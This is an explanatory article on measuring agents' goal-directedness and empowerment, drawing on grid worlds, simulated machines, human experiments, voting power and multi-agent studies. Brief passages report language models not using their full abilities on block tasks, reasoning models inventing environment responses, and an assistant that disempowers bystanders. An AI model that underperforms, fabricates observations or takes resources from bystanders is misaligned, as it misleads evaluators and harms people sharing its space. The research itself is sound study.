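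### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know what the agent wants, we can calculate MEG for every goal in a chosen family and take the highest value. The family might contain every possible utility function over some target variable. For the cheese, we need to consider only whether the mouse wants it, wants to avoid it or doesn't care.

For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues start with some value of β and adjust it repeatedly. Each time, they calculate how much utility the predicted policy would get, then raise β if the real agent gets more or lower it if the agent gets less. This approaches the right value of β when the goal is known. If the goal is unknown, they also adjust a neural network that represents the utility function, but this search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound.

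They tested both versions in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, and wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. When the agent made more of its moves at random, both scores fell towards 0. With the known goal, MEG was 2.4 natural units when a tenth of moves were random and 0.2 when half were.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to up to four, while the agent always followed an optimal policy.

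| Goal squares | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score drops because more policies do well at an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its path better. If the family includes the real goal, the unknown-goal score should be at least as high as the known-goal score. In the first row it is lower, which suggests that the search missed the best utility function.

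Suppose Mr Jones's sprinkler affects the grass only by making the soil wet. Another of their theorems implies that his MEG for the soil is then at least as high as for the grass, because any goal he has for the grass corresponds to a goal for the soil that predicts his behaviour equally well. We can therefore find evidence of a distant goal in the nearer effects of his behaviour, but we can't tell from MEG whether he cares about wet soil for its own sake.

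### Language models

MEG can be low because an agent isn't trying or because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by asking how much of its ability a model uses towards the goal it has been given. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

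A score of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

Two women both want the scrambled lever's lamp on, and both succeed 75% of the time. The first can see the hidden coin clearly, but looks on only half the trials and otherwise moves the lever at random. Her score is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The second always looks, but has poor eyesight and misreads the coin a quarter of the time. She does as well as her eyesight allows, so her score is 1. Both have a MEG of 0.19 bits, if the model contains the coin but not what each woman thinks she sees.

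The hard part is estimating how well a model could do. Everitt and colleagues gave language models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The models could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was noisy. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In a separate test, the models only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers then simulated an agent that made the same estimation errors and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. If a model built shorter towers than this simulated agent, it wasn't making full use of its ability to measure.

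In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they had to do this while a fifth of their actions went wrong and random Wikipedia excerpts interrupted them. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't use their abilities fully, even with five blocks or fewer. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

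These results cover models that were current in early 2025. They exclude reasoning models, which were hard to test because they often invented the environment's responses.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also addresses the problem that an agent may fail through lack of ability. It first tests the agent's basic abilities, then changes the environment in controlled ways. The agent handled intermediate goals well, and changes that left the task equally difficult didn't disrupt its behaviour. Harder tasks did affect it, as did irrelevant features that looked like goals. The study also trains probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the model reasons. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose using probes to measure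 and adjust how rigid a model's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues goals, though they had not yet tested this.

### Candidate goals, missing variables and idle agents

A MEG score depends on which goal we propose. Suppose Mr Jones waters the grass only on dry days. If the proposed goal is green grass without wasting water, his behaviour is the only optimal policy, and his MEG is 1 bit a day. If the proposed goal is only green grass, it predicts what he does on dry days but not on rainy days, when the grass is green anyway, and his MEG falls to 0.7 bits.

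The choice of variables can have an even larger effect. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any agent with a fixed response to each situation has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, since we can always suppose that it wants to do what it does. Measuring a language model's MEG with respect to the text it produces would therefore reveal very little. Leaving out the variable an agent cares about can also make the score misleadingly low. They recommend treating MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent has no goal.

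They also criticise the adaptation test because its result depends on how one describes the system. The mouse example can be drawn with or without mechanism variables. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them, while MEG gives the same result for both.

But MEG can be positive even for behaviour that wouldn't adapt if its effects changed, a weakness the adaptation test avoids. If we treat the size of the rock in the pipe as a decision with eight options, only one of which stops the water, the rock gets the maximum score of 3 bits. Likewise, if Mr Jones waters every evening out of habit, his MEG for green grass is 0.7 bits a day, the same as if he watered only on dry days. If he replaces the grass with gravel, his MEG falls to 0, although he still waters every evening. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under interventions, such as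 a change in how the grass responds to water, might solve this problem, but they leave that for later work.

Another objection is that an able agent that does nothing scores low. For MEG, this depends on what doing nothing achieves. A caretaker who never touches a building's main switch keeps the lights on, so he has a MEG of 1 bit for that goal, whether he wants them on or has forgotten about the switch. The objection is correct for Everitt and colleagues' measure, which is meant to measure whether an agent uses its abilities. If someone asks the caretaker to turn the lights off at night and he ignores the request, he scores below 0, because random switching would do better. His capability, the chance that he would succeed if he tried, is unaffected. A low score on one task therefore doesn't show that a system is harmless, because it may have the ability and use it for something else.

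### Does influence limit goal-directedness?

In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott and colleagues suggested that an agent's influence, together with properties such as adaptation and coherence, might set an upper limit on its goal-directedness. For MEG, this holds only when the agent has no influence.

| System and behaviour | Empowerment (bits) | MEG for "lamp on" (bits) |
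|---|---|---|
| Disconnected lever, always up | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable lever, q = 0.01, always up | 0.00007 | 1 |
| Ordinary switch, always up | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary switch, moved at random | 1 | 0 |
| 100 buttons, always the one that lights the lamp | 1 | 6.64 |

At q = 0.01, the unreliable lever raises the chance of light only from 49.5% to 50.5%. An agent that always takes this slightly better option still has the same MEG as one with a working switch, because multiplying all the utilities by a constant doesn't change MEG. On the panel of 100 buttons, MEG exceeds empowerment. The lamp has only two states, but the person avoids 99 other buttons, which is strong evidence of an aim.

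An agent's influence limits how far it can move the outcome towards its goal. With the unreliable lever at q = 0.01, the best policy succeeds only half a percentage point more often than moving the lever at random. If goal-directedness means how much an agent improves its chances, the group's suggestion is correct. MEG instead measures how clearly behaviour reveals an aim, and the way a person uses even a very weak lever can reveal one.

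## How noise, reach, time and obstacles change control

Someone who always pushes a nearly disconnected lever the right way has a clear aim but very little control. To gain more, they need a lever that has more effects or works more reliably, or surroundings that interfere less. Most studies measure these changes in control with empowerment. Because empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's goals or habits, it changes only when the agent's abilities, its surroundings or the number of steps considered change.

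### Adding actions and restricting them

Adding an action can never lower an agent's empowerment, because the agent could always give the new action a probability of 0. It raises empowerment if and only if the new action's outcome probabilities differ enough from the overall outcome probabilities under the agent's best current mix of actions. The relative entropy of the first from the second, in bits, must be greater than the agent's current empowerment.

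The unreliable lever at q = 0.5 has an empowerment of 0.19 bits, which the agent reaches by using both positions equally often, so that the lamp is on half the time. If an engineer adds a middle position that also leaves the lamp on half the time, empowerment stays at 0.19 bits, because the new position's outcomes match this overall pattern. If the new position always turns the lamp on instead, its outcomes depart from the pattern by 1 bit, and empowerment rises to 0.56 bits. The agent reaches this higher value by using only the new position and "down", because "up" turns the lamp on less reliably than the new position does.

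In a deterministic world, each additional bit of control requires twice as many distinguishable outcomes. Going from two outcomes to four adds one bit, as does going from 512 to 1,024.

Restricting an agent's choices can never raise its empowerment, because the maximum is then taken over fewer possibilities. How much empowerment falls depends on the restriction. On the endless grid, where an agent can step in four directions or stay still, an agent that can change direction once in five steps regains most of the empowerment it would lose if it could never change direction.

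| What the agent may do in five steps | Cells it can end in | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one move throughout | 5 | 2.32 |
| Change its move once | 37 | 5.21 |
| Choose every move freely | 61 | 5.93 |

### Noise

Adding noise to a reading after it is taken can't raise empowerment either. This follows from information theory's data-processing inequality, by which altering a reading without fresh knowledge of the action can't add information about the action. If a camera misreports a lamp's state in a tenth of trials, an ordinary switch's empowerment over the camera's picture is 0.53 bits instead of 1. For the unreliable lever at q = 0.5, it is 0.12 bits instead of 0.19. An agent whose hand slips to the wrong position in a tenth of trials loses the same amount of empowerment in each case.

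Noise can sometimes increase control if it enters before the reading is complete. Suppose a switch raises the water in a tank by 6 cm, and an indicator lights only if the water reaches 10 cm. In still water the indicator never lights, so the switch has no empowerment over it. If a wave adds 5 cm half the time, the indicator lights half the time when the switch is on and never when it is off. This is the sticky lever with "on" and "off" exchanged, so the waves raise empowerment from 0 to 0.32 bits. Physicists call this effect stochastic resonance. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the waves act on the water before the indicator reduces its level to a yes or no.

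### How far ahead to look

If an agent has the option to wait, and waiting leaves the world unchanged, a longer horizon can't lower its empowerment, because the agent can carry out any shorter sequence of actions and then wait for the remaining steps.

Many effects fade over time. Suppose a person sets a lamp with a working switch and then walks away. At each later step, the lamp keeps its state with probability 0.9, and otherwise a fair coin sets it. The switch's empowerment over the lamp is 0.71 bits after one step, 0.27 bits after five and 0.09 bits after ten. A person who wants to control the lamp at a particular time therefore has more control if they stay near the switch until then.

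The horizon can also change which of two places gives more control. The following table shows how many cells an agent can reach, with its empowerment in brackets, from the centre of a sealed room of 3 by 3 cells, from a one-cell doorway between two such rooms, and from a long corridor one cell wide.

| Steps | Sealed room | Doorway | Long corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (2.32 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) |
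| 3 | 9 (3.17 bits) | 15 (3.91 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) |
| 5 | 9 (3.17 bits) | 19 (4.25 bits) | 11 (3.46 bits) |
| 10 | 9 (3.17 bits) | 19 (4.25 bits) | 21 (4.39 bits) |

The best position depends on how many steps the agent has. The sealed room is best for one step, the doorway for three or five, and the corridor for ten. An agent with three steps to dodge something should stand in the doorway, even though its immediate choice of moves there is poor.

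With a very long horizon, empowerment no longer distinguishes between positions. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with enough steps to reach every cell of a maze has the same empowerment wherever it starts. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. A very short horizon misses obstacles that are further away. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a small locked room has the same empowerment as one in an open field.

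### Walls, mazes and getting lost

Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. The agent could step in four directions or stay still, it always knew its position, and walls blocked some of its moves. They reported the lowest and highest empowerment at four horizons, which convert to these numbers of reachable cells:

| Steps | Most confined cell | Least confined cell | Open ground |
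|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 46 | 61 |
| 10 | about 23 | 85 | 221 |

Somewhere in the maze, the agent has as much freedom over two steps as it would on open ground, but nowhere does it have as much over five. (The comparison at ten steps is unfair, because the maze has only 100 cells.)

They then compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with its average shortest distance to all the other cells. Empowerment was generally higher where the average distance was lower, though the match was rough. This interested them because calculating the average distance requires a map of the whole maze, whereas calculating empowerment requires only the part within reach. In this maze, however, ten steps can take the agent to as many as 85 of the 100 cells, so calculating empowerment can still require most of the map.

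According to Salge and colleagues' review, Anthony and colleagues later found a similar relation in a world with a pushable box and in randomly generated networks. The relation did not hold when the box was too far away to reach within the horizon. A local measure can substitute for a global one only if distant parts of the world resemble nearby ones, and as of 2013 nobody had worked out in general when they do.

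The two measures would also diverge if a predator entered the maze. A cell's average distance to the others would stay the same, but an agent that has been eaten gets the same result from every action, so its empowerment is 0. Cells from which many action sequences end with the agent being eaten would therefore have lower empowerment.

Adding a wall to a deterministic maze can't raise the empowerment of an agent that knows where it is, because the wall only removes routes, but it can raise the empowerment of an agent that is lost. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent on an endless grid that must move in one of four directions. If it knows its starting position, it can choose between four known destinations, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. If it has no idea where it started, it can't predict its position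 after any move, and its empowerment is 0. In a closed corridor three cells long, the lost agent can reach the left end by moving left twice or the right end by moving right twice, wherever it started, so its two-step empowerment is at least 1 bit. People also use walls this way to find their way around a dark room.

### Irreversible steps

A person with one match can light a fire or leave it unlit, so the match gives them 1 bit of empowerment over the fire. Once they light a fire they can't put out, their empowerment over it drops to 0.

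Ordinary empowerment counts a place the agent can never leave the same as one it can return from. For an agent at the edge of a deep pit, being able to jump in counts towards its empowerment. This correctly reflects the agent's options at that moment but is a poor guide to how much control it will have afterwards. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent could return to its starting point.

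An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment has some protection against traps, because it considers the options it would have after each step. For example, it will stay out of a pit because it would have few options at the bottom.

### Movable objects and tools

Klyubin and colleagues also placed a box on their endless grid. A fixed box gets in the way, so an agent next to it can reach as few as 58 cells in five steps instead of 61. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, equivalent to 221 different outcomes. The agent can't reach any more cells than before, but it can reach the same cell with the box left in different places.

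If the agent can't see the box, this gain disappears and its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. In a companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues describe an animal that lives in total darkness, where its eyes add nothing to its empowerment. If the animal can also produce a flash of light, it has an extra effect that its eyes can detect, whether or not the flash is useful.

Some objects are useful only in particular places. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid with some internal walls. The taxi can move in four directions, but a fifth of its moves don't go as intended. It can also pick up or drop off a passenger at four marked locations. Its empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was generally high near the centre and low in the corners, but it rose around a marked location where a passenger was waiting. With the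 passenger on board, it rose around the destination instead.

The calculation contained no reward for carrying passengers. The taxi's empowerment rose in some places because it could do something there that it couldn't do elsewhere. Part of the rise at the destination came from the simulation moving the taxi straight back to the centre of the grid after a successful delivery.

### Pendulums, bicycles and gymnasts

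Unlike an agent in a maze, a moving machine usually can't stop wherever it likes, and gravity can magnify or undo its actions. Jung and colleagues simulated a one-metre pendulum with a one-kilogram mass and a motor. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 9.81 newton-metres on the pendulum, but the motor can supply only 5, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth to get it upright.

Every 0.2 seconds, the controller chose among five torques. For each, it predicted the next state and calculated the three-step empowerment there, using all 125 possible torque sequences. It then applied the torque that led to the highest value. The controller was not programmed to raise the pendulum, but it swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. The pendulum's path was close to the one produced by an optimal controller programmed to reach the top as fast as possible.

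The upright position scores well because it is unstable. The effect of a small push to one side grows as the pendulum starts to fall, so slightly different torques soon lead to very different states. At the bottom, gravity pulls the pendulum back and cancels much of the difference.

This advantage depends on the motor being weak. In later simulations that Salge and colleagues describe, controllers with a higher power limit sometimes left the pendulum hanging at the bottom, because a strong motor could reach enough other states from there. They also noticed that momentum sometimes carried a moving pendulum through states of lower empowerment to states of higher empowerment. A maze agent following the same rule would have stopped at the first local peak.

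Jung and colleagues tested two harder systems:

- **A bicycle** that fell over if it leaned by more than 12 degrees, after which no action had any effect and empowerment was 0. The controller kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of initial leans, and many of the starts from which it failed were physically impossible to save.
- **A gymnast** hanging from a bar, modelled as two rods with a motor only at the hips. Using five-step empowerment, the controller swung the gymnast up into a handstand and held it there.

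The designers gave the gymnast a ready-made balancing controller as one of its three actions. The controller worked only close to the handstand, so the empowerment rule still had to get the gymnast there and determine when to use it. The controller then made the fine adjustments.

The results also depend on the settings. Jung and colleagues looked for the shortest horizon that would produce the desired behaviour, and set the noise by trial and error. Too little noise leaves empowerment close to its maximum everywhere, and too much makes the outcomes hard to tell apart. The simulations show that, with suitable settings, an agent has the most control in the positions engineers usually want. This may not hold for other settings or goals, and Jung and colleagues note that the method would fail if someone wanted the pendulum to stay at an oblique angle.

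### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

All these agents looked for a better position in a world with a fixed layout, but the agents in Salge and colleagues' 2014 simulations could change the layout of theirs. Their world was made of blocks, like that of the computer game *Minecraft*. It was 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, with earth in the bottom five layers. An agent could move, pick up one block at a time, put it down or destroy it.

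On each turn, the agent estimated the empowerment it would have after each possible action. It did this by trying 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from the resulting state and counting the different locations where it ended up. It then took the action with the highest estimate. Three agents with different bodies followed this rule for 1,000 turns.

| Body | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Can climb one block at a time | Digs down, then builds staircases out of the blocks |
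| Can't climb | Stays on the surface and changes little |
| Can fly | Clears a shaft through the middle and destroys the blocks |

Blocks only get in the flying agent's way, but the climbing agent can use them to reach the upper levels. The agent that can't climb would never get out of a hole it had dug, so digging would take away most of its options. Its score was still too high, because the random action sequences used to estimate it included digging down, and the estimate counted the underground locations as reachable.

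Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment each body would have in the worlds that the others had built. The climbing agent would have more than the flying one among the staircases, and less in the shaft. The agent that couldn't climb had less than either of them would have, even in the world it had left almost untouched. The comparison separates control gained by moving to a better position from control gained by changing the world. An agent that walks to the centre of a maze doesn't help the next agent to enter, but if it builds a staircase, another climber can use it at once.

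In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world in two, and touching the lava killed the agent. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. The program contained no penalty for dying and no instruction to build a bridge. A dead agent can't affect anything, so its empowerment is 0. Each step towards the bridge seemed to give the agent more options than the last.

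In a third experiment, lava slowly spread across the surface. Different runs from the same starting position ended with the agent on an island, in underground tunnels, or behind a dam and trench. The runs differed because the sequences to test were chosen at random.

Salge and colleagues describe the runs in the published pictures as representative, so the pictures are better evidence of what this rule can produce than of how often it does so. The agents also had a perfect model of their world, including the effects of lava, which a real animal would have to learn.

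### Do people respond to the same conditions?

Salge and colleagues mention experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. The better performance doesn't show that people value control, since a device that responds reliably is also easier to use well.

*Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016) tested this preference more directly. Instrumental divergence is how much the available actions differ in their outcome probabilities. For two actions, the paper's measure of it equals the mutual information between action and outcome when both actions are equally likely.

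Participants chose between virtual rooms, each with two slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. The two machines paid out different mixes of colours in some rooms and the same mix in others. Even when the rooms had the same expected winnings and the tokens were equally unpredictable, participants preferred the rooms where their choice of machine affected the mix of colours.

People might simply have liked the greater variety of tokens, so a second experiment compared rooms where participants played for themselves with rooms where the computer chose for them. Mistry and Liljeholm concluded that people may value control for its own sake. In a later brain-imaging study from the same laboratory, *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*, Norton and Liljeholm (2020) found that a model that treats divergence as a kind of reward predicted people's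 choices better than one based only on money.

A preference for control can affect behaviour only if people can tell how much control they have. In the light-bulb experiment by Gillan and colleagues, participants thought they had some control over a bulb that their actions did not affect. *Stress-Sensitive Inference of Task Controllability* (Ligneul and colleagues, 2022) studied how people form such beliefs. Participants explored a simple environment and predicted what would happen next. The next event depended on the participant's action in some periods and only on the previous event in others.

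The results were consistent with people comparing two models for predicting outcomes. An "actor" model uses both the current situation and the person's action, while a "spectator" model ignores the action. If the actor model predicts better, the person infers that they have control. This resembles calculating the mutual information between action and outcome, given the situation. Stressful events that participants couldn't stop tended to make them rely more on the spectator model and underestimate their control, even though the task was as controllable as before.

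*Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game* (Brändle et al., 2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements, such as water and fire, and combine them to create up to 720 objects. Players tended to try combinations likely to produce objects they could use to make many others. This tendency disappeared in a version of the game without meaningful names or pictures, where players couldn't use what they knew about the world to guess which objects would be useful.

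The sample is very large, but "empowerment" has a narrower meaning here than in the simulations. It is the number of further objects a new object could help create, which is closer to a count of options than to a channel capacity. Also, because the game consists of discovering objects, a player who cared only about discovering as many as possible, and not about control, would have reason to make the same choices.

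The best-known research on loss of control began with animals. In 1967, Seligman and Maier gave dogs electric shocks that some of them could stop by pressing a panel. Other dogs received the same shocks but could not stop them. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier, but many from the second group didn't try. Researchers called this learned helplessness because they thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference.

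In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation. Drawing on later research on rat brains, they argued that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged bad events. When an animal learns that it has control, circuits in the prefrontal cortex suppress the passivity. On this account, the dogs that couldn't stop the shocks gave up because they never had the chance to learn that their actions could work.

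## How other agents raise or lower control

### Voting power

A vote changes the result only when the other votes are evenly split. In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power as the probability that they can decide the result if all the others vote independently, as if tossing fair coins. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* describes this as the first definition of voting power that doesn't depend on knowing anyone's opinions. The measure is also named after John Banzhaf, who applied similar reasoning to the American Electoral College in 1968.

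With an odd number of voters n, a vote decides the result when the other n − 1 are tied. Kurth (2008), in *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option*, gives the probability by counting the ways this can happen:

P = C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people out of a. When the others aren't tied, their majority decides, and it is as likely to be a yes as a no. A vote is therefore an unreliable lever with q = P, and we can calculate its empowerment in the same way.

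| Voters | Probability of deciding the result | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

When the number of voters rises from 3 to 101, one voter's probability of deciding the result, q, falls to about a sixth, but their empowerment falls to about a fortieth. This is because the result reveals little about one person's vote when q is small. A result that matches the vote gives only about 1.44q bits of evidence for it, and a result that doesn't match misleads by about the same amount. Matches are only q more probable than mismatches, so the two effects nearly cancel, and the average is proportional to q². The exact calculation gives about 0.72q² bits.

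In a large electorate of n voters, each voter's chance P of deciding the result is about 0.80/√n. Quadrupling the number of voters halves that chance and reduces each voter's empowerment to a quarter.

The number of votes a member holds can be a poor guide to power. Suppose three members of a council have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The member with 50 votes decides the result in three of the four ways the other two can vote. The other two each decide it in one of four, although one has 49 times as many votes as the other. Their power is equal because either can help the largest member reach 51, and even together they can't pass a motion without that member.

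Poland used Penrose's measure to argue for a new voting system in the Council of the European Union. A citizen's power within a country falls with the square root of its population, so giving each country a weight proportional to that square root would give all citizens about the same influence. Germany, with about 200 times Malta's population, would have had about 14 times its weight. Kurth shows that allowing abstentions doesn't change these proportions. It raises each citizen's power to about 0.98/√n, where n is the number of voters, because a third of the other voters abstain.

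Kirsch (2006), in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, notes that the law assumes voters decide independently. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the random-voting model on American and European elections and rejected it. The probability of casting a decisive vote fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of voters, much faster than the 1/√n the model predicts. A 1/n decline can arise if support for a motion is equally likely to be any percentage. Among 100 other voters, every number of yes votes from 0 to 100 is then equally likely, so the chance of a tie is 1/101, or about 0.01, compared with 0.08 under random voting. If power falls as 1/n, giving citizens equal influence would require voting weights proportional to population.

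Defenders of the measure, including Zyczkowski and Slomczynski in *Voting in the European Union*, reply that it describes potential power, not actual power. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that the coin tosses represent a decision to ignore voters' preferences. Ignoring them is reasonable for someone writing a constitution, who can't know what future voters will want, but it makes the measure less useful to a voter in a place where one party always wins. Unlike empowerment, which ignores only the agent's own habits, Penrose's measure also ignores everyone else's.

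### Other people's policies

When Salge and colleagues calculate empowerment, they hold the outcome probabilities of each action fixed. If other agents can affect the outcome, their policies help determine those probabilities.

Suppose a stairwell lamp has switches at the top and bottom, and flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. Each evening a man downstairs may flip his switch, and then a woman upstairs may flip hers. His empowerment over the lamp depends on what she does.

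| What the woman upstairs does | His empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Never flips her switch | 1 |
| Flips it every evening | 1 |
| Flips it on a random tenth of evenings | 0.53 |
| Flips it on a random half of evenings | 0 |
| Always makes sure the lamp ends up off | 0 |

Suppose a man and a woman each have a switch for the same lamp. If she flips her switch every evening, he can allow for it and keeps full control. If she flips it at random, her flips act as noise. If she always turns the lamp off, she is an obstacle, and he has no control even though the lamp is perfectly predictable.

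She can also help him. Suppose his switch becomes as unreliable as the lever at q = 0.5, which leaves him 0.19 bits. If she checks which way he set it and corrects the lamp when necessary, his empowerment rises to 1 bit, but only for as long as she keeps helping.

### Empowerment in groups

When every agent can affect every other, each one's empowerment depends on what the rest might do. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the other agents' actions as interference, like a second radio station on the same frequency. For two agents that each control one quantity, their method reduces to

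E₁ = ½ log₂[1 + P₁/(N + cP₂)].

P₁ and P₂ are the agents' power limits, N is the variance of the ordinary noise, and c is the fraction of the second agent's power that reaches the first agent's reading. With P₁ = 3 and N = 1, the first agent has 1 bit of control when it is alone. If c = 1/3, the second agent lowers this to 0.66 bits when P₂ = 3 and to 0.40 bits when P₂ = 9.

Agents that can act in several directions also have to decide how to divide their power among them. The calculation finds each agent's best division in turn, treating the others' current choices as noise, and repeats this until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing only its own division.

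This calculation bases interference on what the other agents could do with all their power, not on what they are doing. A strong neighbour that sits still therefore lowers an agent's empowerment as much as an active one in the same position.

Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. A separate agent controlled the motor at each pendulum's hinge and tried to maximise its empowerment over that pendulum's angle. If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the other down. If the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could reach the top together, but each agent then generally had less empowerment than an agent whose pendulum dominated.

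They then gave one agent a different aim: to maximise the other's empowerment. The helped pendulum could stand upright even with a motor that had been too weak to raise it when both agents pursued their own empowerment. The stronger the helper, the weaker the helped pendulum's motor could be.

The second simulation was a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn towards their neighbours' average direction. When they followed only this tendency, they soon all moved the same way, and their average empowerment over their own headings fell. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

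In a variant with 100 agents, one was the leader and all the others maximised its empowerment. They lined up with one another while the leader moved against them, so the leader gained freedom of direction and the others lost some of theirs.

The agents had no instruction to form streams or dominate a partner, but the patterns depend on what the agents try to control. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner (2019), whose agents maximised the number of different views they could reach and formed a single aligned flock. The calculations treat each agent's effects as proportional to its actions, an approximation that is most reliable for small movements.

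### Removing another agent's moves

In traffic, one driver can reduce another's control without touching their car. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure this by counting feasible moves, meaning those that wouldn't cause a collision. If agent i's action leaves agent j with n feasible moves, and the action expected of i would have left n₀, the reduction is

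(n₀ − n)/n₀.

A score of 1 means that i has left j no safe moves. A negative score means that i has left j more safe moves than expected, which George and colleagues call being courteous.

In one example, two cars stand in a lane. If the rear car stays where it is, the front car has six feasible moves: one cell back, staying put, or one to four cells forward. If the rear car pulls forward by one cell, the front car can no longer reverse, which leaves it five moves, a reduction of 1/6, or 0.17. If each move would take the front car to a different cell, its one-step empowerment falls from 2.58 to 2.32 bits.

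The score depends on the expected action, called the *move de rigueur*. The same forward move by the rear car gives three different results under three different rules of the road.

| Expected of the rear car | Feasible moves that would leave | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 0.17 |
| Move one cell forward | 5 | 0 |
| Move two cells forward | 4 | −0.25 |

The same driver is scored as pushy on a road where cars should stop and courteous on one where they should keep moving. This is appropriate for assigning responsibility, since traffic rules affect who should give way, but it makes the score less suitable as a measure of how much freedom the front driver has.

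A third driver can also change the score. In a simulated intersection, one car is trapped between a car behind it and another crossing in front. The rear car's score for the trapped car is 0.7 if the crossing car drives on and 0.4 if it stops, even though the rear car does the same thing both times.

Two agents can hide each other's effects on a third. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) describe a robot crossing a group of pedestrians, where the robot and one pedestrian block the same two moves of another pedestrian. If either had stayed put, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each scores 0. (No single vote made a difference in the 11–0 committee vote for the same reason.) They therefore also calculate the score for groups, replacing all the members' actions at once.

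To avoid blaming everyone nearby, the researchers' method checks single agents first, then pairs, then larger groups, and stops adding agents that make no difference. They tested it on 250 cases in each of three scenarios with eight agents. Checking groups revealed the most additional blockers when agents were close together, especially if they were all forcing their way across an intersection.

These counts weight all of an agent's moves equally, so a driver who loses the one exit they need scores the same as one who loses a move they would never make. The counts also cover only one moment. The original version worked only on a grid, but *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends it to continuous movement.

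### Assistants that raise a person's control

An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants could still help by giving them more control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes three earlier attempts at this. Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) approximated the person's effective empowerment, which is the influence the person actually uses. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a simpler substitute, the number of choices open to the other agent, which they calculated from its states without using its actions.

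All three avoid guessing the person's goals, although, as the toggle board showed, more empowerment doesn't always make anyone's goals easier to reach. They also focus on one assistant and one person, or treat other people as that person's opponents. Yang and colleagues ask what happens to a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. In one of their examples, a scheduling program keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team has trouble finding one.

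Their measure compares the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same surroundings. For each assistant, it adds up the bystander's effective empowerment in all the states visited, counting later states for less. Bystander disempowerment is

D = total with the reference assistant − total with the trained assistant.

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases, so any difference comes from the assistant.

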